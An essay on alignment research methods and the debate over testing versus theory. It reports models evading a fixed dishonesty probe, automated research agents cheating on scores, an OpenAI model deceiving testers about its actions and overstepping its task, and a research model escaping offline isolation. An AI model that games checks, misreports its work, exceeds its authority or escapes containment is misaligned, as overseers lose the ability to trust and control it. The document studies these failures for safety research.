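Data attribution starts from something that a trained model did and looks for the training examples responsible. The direct method is to leave one example out, train again and see what changes, but this takes a separate training run for every example. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain, the influence of a training example z on a query z′ is

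I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The two gradients describe how the losses on the query z′ and the training example z change with the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A high score means leaving out z would raise the loss on z′.

Suppose a network has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has a gradient of (1, 0) and example B has one of (0, 1), so without H they would be equally influential. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, A's influence is 1/4 and B's is 1. Removing A moves the first parameter less than removing B moves the second, because the loss on the remaining data rises faster when the first parameter changes.

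The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Developers rarely train a network that far, and its loss is usually flat in many directions, which is the starting point of singular learning theory. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of influence functions on properties such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself" or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each property, they trained one model with the sentences that contained it and one without, to check that the model learned the property from those sentences. Then they tested whether the approximations ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and how they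 were relevant varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation.

These were small GPT-2-type models. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe earlier work by Laura Ruis and her team on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the model's factual answer appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Another team found that a plain keyword search was better at finding documents that state a fact. Influence functions could still be right, since a model may learn a fact from documents that never state it outright, but their results are hard to check.

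A developer can use influence functions to find training examples that may have caused a behaviour, then retrain the model without them to see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining is necessary because several studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the examples. It takes a lot of computation, even in research. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

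Influence functions predict how the result of a past training run would change if the data were slightly different. They require a trained model and an example of the behaviour being studied, so developers cannot use them to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

### Flagging data with persona vectors

Influence functions often respond to wording instead of meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training data behind a model's violent advice about revenge. The advice also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and the standard method mostly found data about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the team measured influence on the model's internal direction for "evil" instead of on the exact words, they found data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

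Such directions are persona vectors, the differences in average activity that Liu and colleagues used to forecast the side effects of training. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 with an automatic procedure that, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Chen's main result for training was that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait. The score of a training example is

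score = v · (a_data − a_model)

where v is the persona vector, a_data is the model's activity on the reply in the training data, and a_model is its activity on the reply it would write itself. Suppose v stands for flattery, the training reply measures 5 along v and the model's own reply measures 1. The score is 4, so training on the example should make the model more flattering. If the model's own reply also measured 5, the score would be 0, because the model has no more flattery to learn from the example.

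Kowal and colleagues showed that this score roughly approximates an influence function but is much faster to compute. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. An even simpler score, which leaves out the model's own reply, took 57 seconds. To test the methods, they mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal numbers, removed the highest-scoring examples, and retrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Removal substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture.

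They also tried the methods on real conversations. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of conversations rated safest by the simplest score produced the same 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

Developers can make this forecast before any fine-tuning by scoring the data, but it is reliable only when the data resemble the situations in which the trait will appear. Training on mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems can also make a model behave badly elsewhere. On a dataset of such solutions, the simplest score sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and influence functions did better. Developers also have to name the trait in advance, so the method cannot reveal side effects they never thought of.

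Persona vectors can also change behaviour. Adding a multiple of the vector to a model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues proposed that developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then stop adding it when people use the model. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting, but the vector replaces the added line in the prompt.

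Correcting a model after training seems harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in these steering studies. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector taken from the model before that fine-tuning, lowered the rate only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The steered model did better than the original on a test of honesty, so the vector corrected dishonesty much more fully than the rest of the misalignment.

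Liu and colleagues ran the newest test of persona vectors as predictors, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They also found that the values with similar vectors were much the same from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.84. A map of values from one model may therefore be useful for another, even though its forecasts are only moderately accurate.

### Removing a direction during training

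Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents a model from using a chosen internal direction while it learns. Developers first find a direction that represents an unwanted concept. Then, each time the model processes a training example, they remove the part of its activity that lies along that direction:

a_new = a − (a · v) v

where v has length 1. If the activity is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model has to fit the training data without the first component, so training has less reason to build on it. After training, developers stop removing the direction and run the model normally.

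Casademunt's team used CAFT to reduce emergent misalignment without changing the data. Developers can't use it to forecast what a model will learn, because they must already know which concept will cause trouble and where the model represents it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find the direction that represents the concept without labels, using the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that penalises a set of internal features during fine-tuning. To choose the features, developers must first let a copy of the model become misaligned.

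*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an independent test, had less encouraging results. It studied the biases that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves in a model's activity. The researchers removed five directions linked to these biases from a middle layer during fine-tuning. This weakened the biases modestly, but they remained substantial in every model. One possible reason is that training on the same data still favors whatever the removed directions helped the model do, so it can reach the same result through the remaining directions.

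A developer may not need such a precise method. In experiments that included the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had learned on average 93% of a narrow task before emergent misalignment appeared. Stopping training early therefore avoided most of the misalignment and required no knowledge of the model's internal activity. According to the same study, CAFT balances learning the task and avoiding misalignment better, but it requires separate interpretability work for each model.

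### When training spoils the measurement

Developers who use an internal measurement in training may no longer be able to rely on it to check the result. Suppose a company trains a probe, a small classifier, to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, and then penalises the model whenever the probe detects it. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model honest or by changing how the model represents dishonesty so that the probe misses it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has argued that studying such training is reasonable.

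*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has evidence for both views. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests, of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and penalised them when a probe detected harmfulness. With a fixed probe, training moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but their answers stayed harmful, with scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

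The researchers then refitted the probe after every update to the model, using the same labelled examples, and this time the models became much less harmful. In a separate experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still detect both traits after training. A probe trained from scratch on the finished model gave a randomly chosen dishonest example a higher score than an honest one 98–99% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model. For harmfulness, the figure was 85–90%, compared with 88–89% originally.

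However, a probe specifies only what a model should avoid. The models trained against harmfulness hardly ever refused a request. When asked how to make a bomb, one said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled. The honesty training had no such effect, and the model corrected false claims.

How developers use the probe seems to matter too. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the probe kept working when researchers used its scores to choose preferred answers for DPO, but the model partly evaded it when they added the score directly to the loss. In both cases, new probes were again highly accurate. The evidence supports refitting the probe during training and fitting a separate one afterwards. But every refit needs correctly labelled examples, and the study of refitted probes does not show whether the method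 would work under stronger optimisation.

A probe can fail even if nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) mentions a probe whose score fell to 0.261, where guessing gives 0.5, after ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper suggests that the probe may have learned to detect the answer the task requires instead of the true answer. This is a simpler explanation than the model having learned to hide what it knows, which a below-chance score can also suggest. Researchers often fit truth probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the required answer is always the true one and the probe could learn to detect either. When the task requires a lie, a probe that detects the required answer will be wrong about the truth. Researchers can find out which answer a probe detects only by testing it on examples where the two differ,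 as they did with the bracket rules.

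## Can testing and correction stand in for theory?

Most developers rely on trial and error instead of tools that connect training data to a model's aims. Christiano compares training with breeding to argue that trial and error can achieve a lot, and later writers have strengthened his argument.

### Breeding without a theory of genetics

People turned wolves into dogs thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, by breeding the animals that behaved well. Christiano imagines doing the same with humans. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he finds it plausible that it would fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

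A developer has more control than a breeder in several ways. A breeder waits for useful variation to appear by chance and then chooses among whole animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Developers also choose everything a model encounters in training. And a language model learns what people mean by honesty from pretraining text, before anyone starts training it to be honest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote about this, points out that natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it.

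Kosoy replied to the breeding comparison that people bred for friendliness might learn to game whatever measure the breeders used, and the programme could then go completely wrong. Kosoy also argued that breeding friendly humans may be much easier than aligning AI, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI does not. Duncan Sabien of MIRI added that breeders start from a known species, whose members vary in fairly predictable ways. Even so, breeding bulldogs and pugs for their looks also gave the dogs breathing problems.

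Gaming the measure is the more serious worry. Wolves did not know what their breeders wanted, but a language model that understands honesty also understands what an evaluator wants to see, and existing models can often tell a test from real use. The point about friendly humans is weaker for today's assistants, because their pretraining text is full of friendly people and the experiments with documents about well-behaved AIs suggest that developers can make a model imitate such characters. It is stronger for systems far more capable than any person in the text. The pugs' breathing trouble was easy to see, and breeders could have selected against it, so the example supports only the weak reading of Kosoy's argument.

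### Correcting a model partway through training

Developers can also pause training before a model is capable enough to be dangerous, examine it and change the rest of its training. Some writers think this removes much of the difficulty. Fixing all the data and rewards in advance is like aiming a rocket without a good theory of gravity, and developers need less foresight if they can correct the course. They can also use concepts the partly trained model has already learned to specify its goals, instead of guessing which rewards would create the right ones.

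Testing and correction work only if a check at one point in training is informative about later points, and it may not stay informative for long. Olmo's behaviour swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and a small share of conflicting examples overturned the AI clerk's charter motive. Frequent checks would catch such changes if the changes affect the behaviour that developers test.

Kosoy's objection concerns failures that need to happen only once to cause harm. She describes an AI that performs well most of the time but behaves differently at a critical moment, for example by convincing a person to let a dangerous AI out of confinement. Gradient descent might correct the behaviour immediately afterwards, but by then it would be too late. She also considers an AI that developers train in a field with plenty of data and then use in a field with little. It could deliberately fail in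 the second field while hiding its ability to succeed.

A short calculation shows how much testing can establish about rare failures. Suppose that a model fails in a share p of situations and that n independent tests find no failure. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An assistant that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The developer would need about 30 million clean tests to show with the same confidence that it would fail less than once a day on average. Most products don't need that many tests, because a single bad answer does little harm. When one failure is irreversible, the number of tests required becomes impractical. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

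Proponents of correcting a model partway through training concede that the first use of a dangerously capable system is still a new situation. They hope that testing and methods of detecting lies will have shown what its aims are by then. Correction can reduce the difference between testing and use, but not eliminate it.

### Engineers who built first

Engineers have often managed without theory. Simon and colleagues give steam engines and aircraft as examples. People developed aircraft by trial and error and by watching nature. That work helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which later made better aircraft possible.

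The Wright brothers are a good example for Christiano's side because they worked from careful measurements without a complete theory. They came to distrust the published data on wings, so in the winter of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes. In 1902 they made over a thousand glides. They learned to steer and made most of their mistakes in a glider, before they added an engine.

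What they learned carried over because air acts on a wing the same way with or without an engine, and because a wing's behaviour does not depend on whether it is being tested. Nobody knows how far either condition holds for AI. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

This is why Kosoy wants a theory that can extend the results of experiments. Anthropic found, for example, that training on ethical advice made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave much less in tests. A developer may want to know whether the same data will work on a much larger model that spends days on a task. Without an explanation of why the advice helped, the developer can only find out by training the larger model. Kosoy accepts that developers will learn something from such attempts, but worries that they won't learn enough in time unless they stop.

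### How precise do a model's aims have to be?

Trial and error is more likely to work if a model's aims need only be roughly right, so the dispute depends partly on how exact they must be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith, reviewing their argument, accepts much of it. He thinks it quite plausible that today's models have alien aims, and he grants that extreme optimisation of even slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing that humans value.

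Carlsmith denies that developers have to build an AI whose goals could survive such optimisation. They can aim for one that follows instructions safely, which mainly means rejecting "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. This rejection is an attitude to actions rather than to the long-term future. It need not work as it does in a person, provided that the AI behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though altered pictures cause them to make errors.

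Carlsmith breaks an AI's incentive to go rogue into four parts: how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to rogue actions themselves, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power that success would bring. On this account, an AI with peculiar tastes could be safe if it is satisfied with the permitted options and strongly averse to rogue actions. He adds that people who count each strange failure of a model as evidence that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

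Carlsmith's argument makes the weak reading of Kosoy's argument less alarming, since an imprecise tool may be good enough for a target that tolerates error. But it does little to reduce the need for prediction. Carlsmith admits that the stranger a model's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new case. An AI with some long-term goal might also find a harmful way to pursue it that its aversions do not cover, and his argument offers no extra protection against a model that only pretends to be aligned. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power. He hopes developers can make AIs of intermediate ability safe enough to do much of the remaining safety research.

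### AI models that search for remedies

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of that hope in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, power-seeking, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

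For each failure, several agents first surveyed the published methods. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. The rules forbade using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

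The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. The geometric mean of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, for instance, is the cube root of their product, or 0.4. If the last fraction were 0, the geometric mean would be 0, but the ordinary average would still be 0.4. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. The team also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

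The agents found methods that improved the score for all ten failures. Measures that the agents had not optimised are a better test. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure secret from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI simulates multi-turn conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

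These reductions are only partial. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The scores on the benchmarks they optimised are also somewhat too high, because the best of about 150 methods probably scored well partly by luck. If 150 equally good methods differed only through random error in the scoring, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The secret benchmarks matter because this kind of luck does not carry over to a new test.

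The team also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the people could not try their ideas and revise them, while the agents could do so over a hundred times. An agent also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison mainly shows how much fast, cheap trial and error can achieve.

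In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was trying to raise that same audit score, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the small models.

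This is good evidence for Christiano's side. The agents had no theory of training and mostly adapted methods from the literature, yet what they found worked on tests they had never seen. Kosoy, in her reply to Christiano, had doubted that automation could help at all, because the goals of alignment research may be much harder to specify formally than those of other AI research. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, and they name the need for such benchmarks as the main limit of their method. An agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is new, or so mild in today's models that nobody has built a test for it. Failures that appear only over days of work would also take far longer to measure than half an hour of training. The team also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which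 is where the character-trained models in an earlier experiment learned to cheat.

The team found that agents had cheated on the measure in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and it excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents used training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

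One of the team's proposals for future work is to train a model to predict which new failures the next generation of models will have, using only what developers knew about the previous generation. Past generations would provide the training examples. This forecaster would not explain the failures, but if it worked, it would extend results to systems that nobody had yet tested, and so supply something close to what Kosoy says is missing.

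### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessor. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

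Testing worked here, in that a commercial developer found serious faults and withheld the model from the public at some cost to itself. OpenAI plans to put the base model through more reinforcement learning for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This is the cycle of building, testing and repairing that Christiano's side relies on.

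The case also shows that OpenAI could not prevent the faults. It wanted a model that stays within its authority, and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave it strong reason to train for that, but the new model was worse in this respect than the one before. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a possible reason. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If training for persistence made the model overstep its limits, this was a kind of spillover that researchers can forecast with only moderate success. Carlsmith hopes to train models to refuse certain actions whatever the goal, which is close to staying within scope, so his more tolerant target is not always easy to hit.

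When tests miss some failures, catching failures is not as good as preventing them. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a sound model, 75% produce a model with faults that the tests reveal, and 5% produce a model with a fault that the tests miss. A company that discards every model that fails and trains again until one passes will release a sound model in 20 out of 25 cases, or 80%, compared with 20% if it did no testing. The other 20% of its releases will have a hidden fault, and repeating the same process does not change that share. To reduce it, the company needs better tests or a way of training that produces fewer hidden faults. If the company adjusts the training until a model passes, the share may fall or rise, depending on whether the adjustments remove the fault or only the signs that the tests detect. Inaccurate reports by a model about its own actions are an especially worrying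 fault because some tests rely on those reports.

Some failures happen before any release test. On 20 September, a different OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline during training got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the breach after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Nothing suggests lasting harm followed, but a more capable system might do a great deal in that time.

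### Safety cases for training runs

On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify training runs as well as releases. Under the proposal, a developer would produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

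In a safety case, a developer has to explain why good test results should carry over to the situation in which the system will operate. Aviation engineers can base part of that explanation on well-tested theories of materials and airflow, but AI developers have to give it without a theory of generalisation. OpenAI, which has more experience of training large models than almost any other company, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Kosoy described much the same difficulty.

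For now, OpenAI relies mainly on containment during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but that alignment is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself. Frontier models therefore train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, which other models try to break out of to find weaknesses. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models with these safeguards on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

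A safety argument based on isolating a model requires much less knowledge of the model's aims, so it can partly replace a theory of training. But the argument holds only while the model is isolated. Customers want models that act on the internet and on customers' own files, and once a company releases such a model, its safety depends much more on its aims.

In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

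Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average next-token loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. Scaling laws predict the loss, so a developer could forecast roughly when a model will reach a perplexity threshold. But perplexity gives little information about whether the model is safe to train further. The Olmo checkpoints whose behaviour varied so widely had almost the same loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal uses perplexity, which researchers can predict, to decide when companies must present evidence about the aspects of training that researchers cannot predict.

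### Could theory do any better?

All this would matter less if a theory of training were impossible to find. Capable people have looked for one for decades without success, which is one reason to doubt that it can be found. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning has worked well only recently, so researchers have many new regularities to explain and can test their ideas quickly by experiment. Far more people now work on the problem, including physicists and neuroscientists, and most major sciences took at least several decades to develop.

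That last point is a good reason to keep working on theory, but also not to count on it. Companies are training more capable models now, and a theory that matures in thirty years will not help anyone decide whether next year's models are safe. The ten open problems that Simon and colleagues hope to see solved within a decade do not include predicting a model's goals.

Another doubt is that large language models are too complicated to explain with a theory. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining them from first principles will take a long time, but they expect theories of small parts of the system to be useful long before that, as the theory of learning rates already is. They also argue that identifying the right basic objects lets people ask better practical questions, just as knowing that matter consists of atoms helped every other science. This is plausible, but the successes they list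 concern efficient training, the choice of optimiser and tracing outputs to data. Only the last bears directly on what a model learns to pursue.

AI may also work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human scientists working with AI are more likely to make the important advances. They add that if people are to oversee AI systems at all, they will need a theory they can understand themselves. The experiment with automated researchers gives some reason to think AI could help. Agents do well when they can score their attempts, and they could score a theory's predictions by training a model and comparing them with the result. But this would check the theory only on models that are safe to train. For the systems that worry Kosoy, someone would have to judge whether the theory's assumptions still hold, which no benchmark can do.

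Yudkowsky expects both solutions on paper and experiments on weak systems to fail, and would leave the problem to people with augmented intelligence. So someone can accept the strong reading of Kosoy's argument without believing that theory is the remedy. Kosoy is more hopeful, because she expects powerful AI to arrive later than Yudkowsky does and has some confidence in her own research programme.

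A theory could fail in the same way as a series of tests, with predictions that are right for every system developers can safely try and wrong for the first one they cannot. But a theory has the advantage of explicit assumptions, so engineers can examine each one and ask whether a more capable system would violate it, which they cannot do with only a record of good behaviour.
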